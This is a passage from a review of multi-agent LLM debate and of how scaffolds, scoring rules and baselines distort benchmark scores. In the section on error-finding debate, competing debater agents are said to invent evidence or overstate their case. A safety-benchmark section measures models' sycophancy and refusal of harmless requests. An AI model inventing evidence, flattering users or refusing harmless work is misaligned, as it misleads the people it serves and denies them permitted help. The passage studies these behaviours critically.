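Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is less trustworthy because agents had only 350 output tokens. In a pilot on MMLU-Hard with the same limit, reading other agents' reasoning made Ministral write more, and 82.2% of its answers became unreadable. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 for MMLU-Hard but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard. Many of the correct answers that Ministral seemed to abandon on GSM-Hard may have been cut off.

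The differences on MMLU-Hard are also less certain than the paper's statistics imply. For Ministral, debate and revising alone differ by only ten of 300 team answers, and the test named in the paper cannot give a p-value as low as the reported 0.002 for such a gap. The reported value probably comes from counting individual agents' answers, which are not independent. With every model, debate used more than twice as many tokens as revising alone.

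### Why revision might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In the paper's model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent reads a set of answers that includes its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

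Let p be the agent's probability of answering correctly, W its total weight, and m the number of answers it reads, of which c are right. Its new probability is

p′ = (pW + c)/(W + m).

If the agents it reads are right with probability p on average, the expected value of c is mp, and so

E(p′) = (pW + mp)/(W + m) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, a martingale. Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p is 60%. If three of the five first answers are right, each agent's weight on the right answer becomes 6 out of 10, and p stays at 60%. Four right answers would raise p to 70%, and two would lower it to 50%. A single debate can raise or lower p, but the average across debates stays at 60%, no matter how many rounds they run.

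The result is about individual agents, but the team's vote can still change. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but their answers are now correlated, so the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams lost some of the benefit of voting in a similar way.

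Choi and colleagues tested whether debate itself helps by running five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks and comparing the agents' opening vote with their vote after debate. The comparison favours debate, because the opening vote uses five model calls and two rounds of revision bring the total to fifteen. With Llama, the opening vote averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. With Qwen, the opening vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%, but the whole difference came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and the same form of debate 76.0%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, one round of debate scored within a point of the vote.

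The martingale's fit to the data is less clear. Choi and colleagues plot the average agent's accuracy over five rounds, and most of the lines are nearly flat. But the plots seem to begin after the first exchange, when much of the change may already have happened. For example, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the average debater scored 54.0% in the first plotted round. Debate also made the Qwen agents worse on formal logic, where their average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the five rounds.

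Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents changed a wrong answer to a right one more often (7.6% of cases) than a right answer to a wrong one (4.0%). In ten teams of mixed models, the opening vote among three agents scored 84.6%, one round of exchange raised it to 87.2%, and three more rounds added nothing. So agents can gain from reading one another's answers, but a vote over more independent answers gains at least as much for the same number of calls.

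The rule used to extract answers can also change whether debate or voting scores higher. With Choi and colleagues' rule, Qwen scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with voting on GSM8K. With the rule from Du and colleagues' earlier work, it scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting. The older rule missed many correct answers, and debate may have led agents to write answers in a format that the rule could extract. The newer setup may also have faults, since a single agent using the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7%, below the 7B model's 87.1%. The limit of 512 output tokens may have cut off some of the larger model's solutions.

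### Where the martingale argument fails

The model's most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a valid proof gets the same weight as a careless guess. If agents can recognise good reasoning, they will give right answers more weight than wrong ones, and accuracy will rise. In the example above, if three of the five answers were right and each right answer counted as one and a half, the agents would move from 60% to about 65%. The theorem therefore describes agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and it doesn't rule out useful debate among agents that can.

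The proof also assumes that each agent's probability of being right equals the average among the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail in a ring of four, the layout in AutoGen's tutorial. In an example from Choi and colleagues, only one of the four starts with the right answer. The agent opposite doesn't see that answer in the first exchange, so its chance of being right falls below its neighbours' and may then rise as it reads their answers. But in their experiments, sparse debates still behaved almost like martingales.

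Teams of different models can also break the condition, because some members are more likely to be right than others. The team's average belief may still be a martingale if every agent reads all the others and has the same total weight, which in this theoretical model means that new answers sway them all equally. For debate to help in that case, the better models would also have to be harder to sway, or their answers would have to count for more.

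Choi and colleagues tried to build such a bias into debate without access to the right answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the majority. In another, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average for a two-round debate with Qwen from 73.3% to 76.3%, just below the opening vote's 76.9%. The changes mainly kept agents from abandoning correct answers that the opening vote had already produced.

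### Different models, personas and confidence

Zhang and colleagues proposed mixing models to improve debate's poor results. In their method, Heter-MAD, each reply comes from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. With Du and colleagues' debate method, the mix averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, against 74.3% for GPT-4o mini alone and 69.9% for Llama alone. They report a 6.4% improvement over the average of the two models, but the gain over GPT-4o mini was 2.4 points. With AgentVerse, the mix did worse than GPT-4o mini alone.

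A single chain-of-thought call to GPT-4o mini costs much less than a debate and scored slightly higher than the best mixed team, averaging 77.0% across the paper's results. Zhang and colleagues did not compare Heter-MAD with a vote over answers from both models.

Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and the difference was almost the same on a second set of questions. Mixing models did help. On knowledge questions, weaker teams sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more, but voting produced this gain more often than debate did.

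There were some exceptions. Teams made up only of the stronger models scored 0.44 points higher with debate. Teams of five agents drawn from four models tied with a vote over fifteen answers. One type of these teams beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU, but that was one of twenty comparisons of team type and benchmark, so it could be due to chance.

Personas are an easier way to make agents differ, and many frameworks encourage developers to write them. Ferreira and colleagues gave identical models personas such as a Roman jurist or a Zen master. Three very similar personas lowered debate's accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with no personas. More varied personas lowered it less. The loss was smaller for stronger models, and these personas were deliberately odd, so the result is weak evidence about how a well-chosen role would affect a larger model. In Choi and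 colleagues' test, debate among agents with ordinary roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote among the same agents, a difference of five questions.

Zhu and colleagues propose two changes that address the martingale argument more directly. The first is to sample more answers than there are agents and start the debate with the most varied set. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of ten samples give the right answer, 72, and the other four each give a different wrong number. A vote would return 72, but the most varied set of five would contain it only once. The method suits questions where the right answer is rare among the samples, provided the agents can recognise it. The extra samples also count towards the budget.

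Their second change is to have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reward confidence that matches accuracy and to teach agents how to use one another's ratings. If confidence tracks accuracy, right answers carry more weight and the martingale no longer holds. They report better results than ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. But training changes the model, so attributing the gain to debate would require a comparison with a vote among copies of the trained model, weighted by the same confidence ratings.

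### A debate designed to find errors

The strongest case for debate comes from a different kind of task, judging whether another model's answer contains an error. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the ReaLMistake benchmark by having two different models debate and a judge decide. If the judge could always side with whichever debater was right, errors would fall by 18% to 77%, depending on the task and the pair of models.

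They argue that ordinary debates waste this potential because the agents are trying either to win or to agree. Agents that try to win have no reason to be informative. They may invent evidence or overstate their case, and a sensible judge may learn nothing from them. Agents that try to agree drop disagreements that the judge needed to hear. In the experiments, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger single model for four of the six pairs. Consensus debate scored close to the average of its two members, because the better one often gave up a correct judgement.

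Their alternative, ColMAD, asks debaters to supply evidence that the other has missed, accept good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. Debaters must also quote their evidence, and the system checks that each quotation matches the source exactly. ColMAD was the only debate method tested that beat the stronger single model on average. Chen, Niu and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency and voting with the same token budget, which is a harder test than using the same number of calls.

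This result deserves more weight than a win over a plain call, but it does not isolate the conversation. The quotation check gives the judge information that independent answers lack, and a single model could use the same check. The measure also matters. They used the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain errors) and recall (the share of errors found), and gives more weight to recall:

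F2 = 5 × precision × recall/(4 × precision + recall).

If half the answers contained errors, a judge that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F2 score of 0.83. Some of ColMAD's advantage could therefore come from flagging answers more readily. Comparing the methods at the same false-alarm rate would show how much.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also favours multiple agents, arguing that they can make better use of computation. The MADIAVE paper reports that its debate system, which infers unstated product attributes, wins with the same number of calls, though debaters can still read much more text in those calls.

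### What separates the wins from the losses

Debate does worst when copies of one model argue over short-answer questions and the result is compared with a vote over equally well-prompted answers. The copies have the same knowledge, and a vote already provides most of the benefit of their different attempts. BenchAgent's debate with GPT-4.1 fits this pattern on most benchmarks, although its baseline was a single agent with tools rather than a vote.

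Many of the reported wins for debate come from systems that also add something else, such as checked quotations or trained confidence. AgentVerse beat chain-of-thought on HumanEval by about seven points with GPT-4o mini, but it could run the programs it wrote. These additions may well be worth having, but a comparison can't show that debate is needed to benefit from them unless the control has them too, and it usually doesn't.

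Debate may also help when the votes disagree. With Llama on MuSiQue, Hu and colleagues found that debate corrected 16 answers and spoiled two when all three votes differed. When at least two votes agreed, it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. Picking from three different answers is almost random, however, so a few more votes might have helped too. Debating only after a three-way split would also miss those 31 corrections, where two or three votes had agreed on a wrong answer. The paper describes these cases, 66% of those where debate helped, as unanimous votes, but its own table lists 17 as unanimous and 14 as split two to one. Debating only after a three-way split raised accuracy over the best fixed method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, gains too small to rule out chance.

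Most of this evidence comes from models well behind those in use in late 2026. Stronger models might judge arguments better, as the small gain for Ferreira and colleagues' strongest teams suggests. But they might also conform more. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents using Qwen2.5-32B gave the previous round's most common answer 95.4% of the time, more than agents using any of the smaller models. A stronger model's samples may also all contain the same error, as Ding found with GPT-4.1. Voting can't correct such an error, and debate among copies of the model would start from it.

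Results for the few reasoning models in these studies are mixed. For three Qwen3.5 models, debate beat a vote among nine independent answers by an average of three points across GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. But the vote also scored two or three points below a single agent on GSM8K, and eight to eleven points below on MMLU-Pro. Voting rarely lowers a good model's score that much, so output limits may still have been cutting off some of the independent answers, as they did at first on GPQA Diamond.

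The corrected GPQA results are more informative. Debate tied with the vote there while generating about 0.6 times as many tokens, because agents that had read others' answers finished sooner. That saving could be substantial when each answer takes tens of thousands of tokens. But longer answers also give the agents more to read. With three agents that reasoned at length, the prompts in the third round reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens. For such models, debate could cost less than voting if output tokens make up most of the bill, but more if input and output tokens count equally.

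## Why do scores from different frameworks mislead when set side by side?

On GSM8K, AutoGen scored 87.42% in BenchAgent, the common test setup built by Fu and colleagues, but only 4.55% in the 22-framework comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, which used a newer model. The two tests had little in common beyond using AutoGen and GSM8K by name, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that the library or the model became drastically worse.

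| | BenchAgent | 22-framework comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| Agents | One that can run Python, and a critic without tools | A solver and a verifier, both with web search |
| When they stop | After at most five rounds | No stopping rule |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Questions | 400 from the test set | Apparently all 7,473 in the training set |
| AutoGen's score | 87.42% | 4.55% |

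The exhausted quota that Rasheed and colleagues blame for AutoGen's result can explain only part of the 83-point gap. Frameworks that ran normally in the same experiment scored about 44%, probably because of a fault in the shared test setup. AutoGen scored 40 points lower, so correcting for the quota would still leave about 43 points between its two scores.

### One name, several systems

Studies disagree even about whether AutoGen helps on MATH. The table compares AutoGen with each study's own single-agent baseline, in per cent. It includes Wu and colleagues' original 2023 result and results from MASLab, Huang and colleagues' shared codebase.

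| Study | Model | System called AutoGen | Baseline | Baseline score | AutoGen score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Assistant and a user proxy that runs its code | Plain call | 55.2 | 69.5 | +14.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Conversation with code execution and memory | Plain call | 72.8 | 72.8 | 0.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | Conversation with code execution and memory | Plain call | 82.4 | 81.4 | −1.0 |
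| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Agent with Python, and a critic without tools | Agent with Python | 67.7 | 41.1 | −26.6 |

The baselines also differ across studies, so the figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. BenchAgent's single agent can run Python, which makes it harder to beat than a plain model call. Fu and colleagues also drew their 400 problems only from the hardest of MATH's five levels, while Wu and colleagues used all 5,000 test problems.

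AutoGen's 41.1% is low for GPT-4.1, so the stronger baseline probably isn't the main reason for the 26.6-point deficit. Fu and colleagues list 49% on MATH for AutoGen's official implementation or published result, and 52% for an independent rebuild outside BenchAgent. Those figures may come from other models, but they suggest that part of the deficit comes from BenchAgent's version of AutoGen.

On the programming tasks in MBPP, AutoGen did better relative to its baseline in BenchAgent than in MASLab, so MASLab's results do not consistently favor AutoGen. It scored 5.3 points above the single agent in BenchAgent, but in MASLab it scored 5.0 points below the plain call with Llama and 21.6 below with Qwen. Readers therefore can't assume that AutoGen's advantage or disadvantage in one study will hold in another, even after subtracting the baseline.

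The same benchmark name can refer to different test sets. For AIME, BenchAgent uses the 2025 problems and MASLab uses the 2024 problems. BenchAgent's version of HumanEval has 131 problems, while MASLab's scores are consistent with the full set of 164.

Moving a system into a common codebase can change it as well. OWL-Roleplaying is a multi-agent system designed for GAIA. To save money, Huang and colleagues allowed it fewer retries than the original. They also limited each task to 12 turns and stopped any task that needed more than ten web interactions. With GPT-4.1, OWL failed 66% of the tasks. Tool errors caused 45.0% of the failures and wrong final answers only 36.7%, so looser limits might have produced quite a different score.

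Carefully reimplementing a method can preserve its score, though. Huang and colleagues measured 65.20% on MATH with their own version of AFlow, which automatically searches for a good workflow, and 65.06% with the official code.

### Five ways to score the same answers

Two teams could run identical code on identical questions and still report different accuracies if they score the answers differently. Huang and colleagues tested this on MATH by applying five scoring methods to the outputs of multi-agent systems that all used Llama 3.3 70B. People then checked how often each method scored the answers correctly.

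| Scoring method | How it works | Agreement with human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step model judge | Llama 3.3 70B extracts the final answer, then compares it with the reference | 98.59% |
| xVerify | A 9-billion-parameter model trained to check answers gives a verdict in one call | 98.35% |
| DyLAN's rule | Text matching, from the code of the multi-agent system DyLAN | 65.65% |
| HF rule | Text matching | 41.65% |
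| Hendrycks-style rule | Text matching, as in the original MATH evaluation | 27.29% |

All five percentages are consistent with a sample of 425 answers. If that was the sample size, the two model-based methods differ by one answer, so they are equally good for practical purposes.

The text-matching rules agreed poorly with human judgment. The Hendrycks-style rule agreed with a human 27% of the time. A rule that marked every answer wrong would do almost as well, agreeing about a quarter of the time, because most systems in MASLab solved roughly three-quarters of these problems.

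AgentVerse scored 79.0% with the two-step judge and 25.6% with the Hendrycks-style rule. The gap came entirely from scoring, but if the two scores appeared in different papers, it would look like a major difference in reasoning.

The choice of rule also changed the ranking. MAV, in which several models verify candidate answers, came first with the two-step judge and tenth with DyLAN's rule. DyLAN moved up from fifth to third under its own rule. The rise is small and could have other causes, but it is consistent with developers writing prompts that suit their own scorer. Huang and colleagues warn that such prompts can inflate a score without improving reasoning.

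Rankings change easily because the real differences between methods are small. In MASLab's main MATH results with Llama, all twelve methods score within ten points of each other, so a scoring rule that rejects slightly more of one method's correct answers can lower its rank by several places.

Multi-agent systems may be especially prone to this problem, because the last message can come from a solver, a critic or an aggregator, each with its own prompt. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. A solver might write "1/2", while a judge closing a debate might write that both sides agree on one half. A human would accept both, but a text-matching rule might accept only the first, and the debate would seem to have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

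Model-based scoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A method that matches human judgments 98.4% of the time still gets about one answer in 60 wrong. If those errors fall mostly on one system, they could account for a gap of a point or two between two systems' scores.

### When the scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can also change the question before the model sees it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct, a multi-agent design, and map-reduce, which splits a prompt among separate workers and combines their replies.

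Across 60,112 scored answers, ReAct and the multi-agent design each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

Judging by the logs, map-reduce seems to have differed because of how it split up the questions. Many were multiple-choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. Gringras found option markers in 75 of 150 prompts before splitting and in at most five of the prompts at any worker position afterwards. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final step, which still had the original question and its options, had to turn their replies into a choice.

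Gringras then asked five models the same questions in both formats. The table shows how the score changed when the options were removed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change without answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resisting pressure to agree with the user | +19.6 points |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | +4.8 points |
| AI Factual Recall | Remembering facts, with no safety content | −1.0 points (not significant) |
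| MMLU | General and academic knowledge | −9.2 points |

These shifts of about 5 to 20 points, which Gringras highlights, measure the effect of the question's format. The effect of the scaffold alone was far smaller. When Gringras gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers, the models passed 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items, the same number as without the scaffold. On open questions, they passed 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it.

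In the format comparison, a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences in measurement and does not claim that models become safer when the answer options are removed. Elsewhere in the study, replacing the model judge with a keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

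The MMLU result matters most for ordinary accuracy scores. Models can use the answer options to rule out bad answers or guess, but must otherwise produce the answer themselves. If one framework passes the options to every agent and another drops them while dividing up the work, their scores come from different tests with the same benchmark name. Adding a fixed number of points to every map-reduce result wouldn't correct for this, because removing the options raised some scores and lowered others.

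### Published scores in a shared scaffold

Running every model through the same scaffold would seem to avoid these problems. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for seven agent benchmarks in *UniACE*. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaced its prompts, tool format and control loop with a single shared version. They then compared the new scores with the originally reported ones. The table shows some of the largest changes, in per cent.

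| Tasks | Model | Original scaffold | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| AgentBench, databases | Llama 2 70B | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2 | 85.1 |
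| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9 | 69.3 |

Some models scored higher with the shared scaffold and others scored lower, so it isn't simply easier or harder. On web shopping, GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over Llama 2 shrank from 58.5 points to 1.6. The original scores made Llama 2 look almost incapable of the task.

The score change is easiest to explain on the database tasks. AgentBench's original scaffold required models to write each action as text in a particular format, and it often failed to parse GPT-3.5 Turbo's output. UniACE uses structured tool calls instead. Zhu and colleagues infer from the execution logs that most of the 26.6-point gain probably came from fewer parsing failures.

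The reversal on τ-bench's retail tasks is harder to interpret. GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 41 points originally but trailed it by 27 in UniACE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. This is plausible, but would also mean that the shared scaffold suits GPT-4o badly, at least for these tasks. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-4o was still ahead in UniACE, by 44% to 38%. A ranking from a shared scaffold is fairer because every model faces the same conditions, but those conditions can still favour one model. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and describe their aim as making the scaffold's influence explicit.

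The before-and-after comparison also has weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues took the original scores from the benchmarks' own reports instead of rerunning the benchmarks, so some of the change may come from updated models, different judges or chance. The paper lists a limit of 20 steps per agent, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 on the telecom tasks, so it is unclear how the limit was applied. It may apply to each turn of a conversation instead of the whole task. If it did cut some runs short, it could have contributed to DeepSeek's losses.

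### Why no single correction works

Frameworks don't add or remove a fixed number of points, so one can't measure the difference between two frameworks once and use it to correct every published score. Emde and colleagues showed this in MASEval, an experiment that tested three models in each of three frameworks.

The table gives the percentage of goals that two models achieved on the travel tasks in two of the frameworks.

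| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Haiku's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 90.4 | 59.8 | +30.6 |
| LlamaIndex | 59.5 | 71.0 | −11.5 |
| Change from smolagents to LlamaIndex | −30.9 | +11.2 | −42.1 |

Haiku scores 30.9 points higher with smolagents than with LlamaIndex, while GPT-5-mini scores 11.2 points lower. Estimating the smolagents scores by adding the same number to both LlamaIndex scores would therefore still leave Haiku 11.5 points behind GPT-5-mini. The best compromise, adding 9.85 points to each, would underestimate Haiku's score by 21 points and overestimate GPT-5-mini's by the same amount.

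A more elaborate formula wouldn't help either, because it would have to turn the higher LlamaIndex score into the lower smolagents score, and no formula that keeps scores in the same order can do that. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the framework depends on the model.

The usual way of comparing published results makes this worse because each score may come from a different framework. If one company reports Haiku in LlamaIndex and another reports GPT-5-mini in smolagents, the models look about equal, at 59.5 and 59.8. If the frameworks are swapped, Haiku leads by 19.4 points. Depending on which frameworks are chosen, the same four scores can produce a large win for Haiku, a moderate win, a tie or a loss.

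Some of this could be noise. If each score had a standard error of four points, Haiku's 11.5-point deficit in LlamaIndex would be about two standard errors. That would suggest Haiku really is behind there but wouldn't be conclusive, especially since the example was picked for being striking. The 42.1-point change in Haiku's lead would be more than five standard errors, so the evidence against a single correction is much stronger than the evidence for the order of the models in LlamaIndex.

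Interactions of similar size appear in other studies. In UniACE, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo on the retail tasks changed by 68 points between scaffolds. Gringras found that map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a difference of 35.6 points. The average effect of map-reduce would have poorly predicted the change in either model's score.

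A fixed correction would be reasonable if a framework shifted every model's score by about the same amount. Testing this requires running several models in both frameworks, and those models then need no correction. Applying the correction to an untested model assumes that its score would shift by a similar amount, which is a risky assumption given these results.

### Weak baselines and favourable benchmarks

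A comparison within a single study avoids most of these problems, but the researchers still decide what to compare a new system with and on which questions. Either choice can produce an apparent gain.

MASLab's results show how much a comparison depends on the baseline. The table gives the number of multi-agent methods, out of nine, that had a higher average score than each baseline across the same ten benchmarks.

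| Baseline | Methods ahead, Llama 3.3 70B | Methods ahead, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Single call with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Self-consistency | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Most of the multi-agent methods beat a plain call with Llama, but none beats self-consistency with Qwen. Many of the margins are under two points, so the number of methods that beat each baseline could easily change in another run. But a plain call, with its single attempt, is clearly the easiest baseline to beat and the least informative.

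The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. All six multi-agent designs in BenchAgent scored higher than the single agent on MBPP, and all six scored lower on GSM8K, AIME and MMLU-Pro. Papers using the same systems and the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether multi-agent designs beat a single agent, depending on whether they tested only MBPP or only AIME.

Debate gives a more realistic example, since most papers use several benchmarks. In BenchAgent, it beat the single agent by an average of 3.7 points on five of the ten benchmarks and lost by an average of 9.4 on the rest. Debate would have the higher average in 34 of the 120 possible sets of three benchmarks. On the most favourable set (HumanEval, MBPP and HotpotQA), it would lead by 5.9 points, even though it trails by 2.9 points when all ten count equally.

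This can happen even when researchers choose benchmarks honestly. A team that develops a system on mathematics problems will tend to adjust its prompts until the system does well on mathematics, and then report those results. Such a report could miss losses on other benchmarks, as MASLab's results for MAV show. With Llama, MAV beat the plain call by 6.6 points on MATH, but scored 17.2 points lower on GSM-Hard, which also tests mathematics, and 3.2 points lower on average across all ten benchmarks. With Qwen, the gain on MATH disappeared and the average loss grew to 13.3 points. Some of these losses may come from MASLab's rebuild of MAV, because Huang and colleagues had versions only for MATH and MMLU and adapted the MATH version for general use.

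## How do published model scores and leaderboards depend on the scaffold?

A company that releases a model also chooses the scaffold used to produce the scores in its announcement. Some of those scores now come from several copies of the model working together.

### Official scores from teams of agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports several results on BrowseComp. The agents that did the research could search the web, fetch pages and run code.

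| Setup | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Team of five agents | 1 million each | 85.4% |
| Orchestrator with subagents | None for the orchestrator | 88.5% |

In the five-agent team, every agent sees the full question and has the same tools. The agents message one another as they work, and one of them submits the answer. In the orchestrator design, the orchestrator has no search tools, so it can only start subagents and wait for them all to report back. Both designs are closer to dividing up a search than to debate.

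BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the orchestrator correctly answered about 53 more than the single agent. The five-agent team answered about 14 more, which could easily be luck. The orchestrator's lead is probably real, but it had no token limit, so the gain may come from extra searching as much as from the division of labour. The first version of the card mistakenly listed a limit of 1 million tokens for the orchestrator. Until Anthropic corrected this six days later, readers could have thought that the orchestrator won with a tenth of the single agent's token limit.

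Although the five-agent team's combined token limit was half the single agent's, Anthropic reports that its multi-agent setups used more tokens than the single agent, which presumably stopped well short of 10 million on most questions. The clearer benefit was speed. The team took about a fifth of the time, by an estimate that converts tokens to time at fixed rates and adds the time spent on tools. Most of the saving came from hard questions. The team was no faster on questions that earlier Claude models always got right.

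Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single-agent result (90.5%, by subtraction). Ten agents with 1 million tokens each have the same total allowance as one agent with 10 million, so the limits were more even than in the orchestrator's case, but the team still cost more per question.

Anthropic got these scores from a pre-release configuration of Opus 5, with an unreleased effort setting and without its safeguard classifiers. It describes them as a guide to "relative, but not absolute" performance. The 3.1-point gain is therefore more informative than the 93.6% score, which doesn't belong in a table of scores for commercially available products.

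Extra tokens may explain much of what these teams gain. Anthropic reported in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic also estimated that agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. At those rates, a team would use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

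On an internal research test, Anthropic's system of a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and outsiders can't run the test. The result also doesn't show how the single agent would have done with four times the tokens. Anthropic's engineers said that teams work mainly because they help a system use enough tokens on a problem. A single agent eventually fills its context window, while each agent in a team has its own.

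A team's advantage over a single agent can also depend on the time limit. On ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. A team of three Opus 4.8 agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, but the scores for all the designs converged near the end. The team's clear lead under a short time limit would therefore mostly disappear under a long one.

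### What comparison tables leave out

Comparison tables often leave out some of the details that companies publish with scores like these. A table by R&D World (2026), a trade publication, labels only some of its BrowseComp scores.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Setup not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | – |
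| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 84.4% |

Opus 4.8 is level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it runs as a single agent and four points ahead when it runs as several. With several agents, it also scores slightly higher than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 the weaker model overall. In benchmark listings, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 83.2% without its "agent swarm" and 86.3% with it. The swarm would move Kimi from a point behind the single Opus 4.8 agent to two points ahead.

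In the same table, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding tool. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7%, with no scaffold named. The scaffolds may differ, so the 0.7-point lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model.

Scores from the same company can also become incomparable over time. Before testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed its BrowseComp scaffold to block more websites that might reveal the answers, and to use the same reasoning mode and method of condensing long histories for every model. It then reran the older models, so their scores differ from those in earlier cards. This was the right thing to do, but a chart of the originally published scores would mix improvements in the models with changes to the scaffold.

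A small scaffold fault can also look like a weakness in the model. For DRACO, a test of long research reports, Anthropic's scaffold used to grade only the text between two tags. At high reasoning effort, models occasionally left the tags out, so the scaffold scored complete reports as empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file, and in control runs this recovered the lost scores.

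### Coding leaderboards and the missing rerun

Scaffolds also affect leaderboards on which every entry is a single agent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark, especially for weaker models. The programming interface used to reach the model can also matter. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

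These are maximum differences, though, and agent scores also change when someone repeats the same test. Liu and Han (2026) compared scaffold changes with such reruns in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold switched a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Rerunning the same scaffold also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

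They also tested four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. The table gives pass rates in per cent, with two numbers for each combination they ran twice.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
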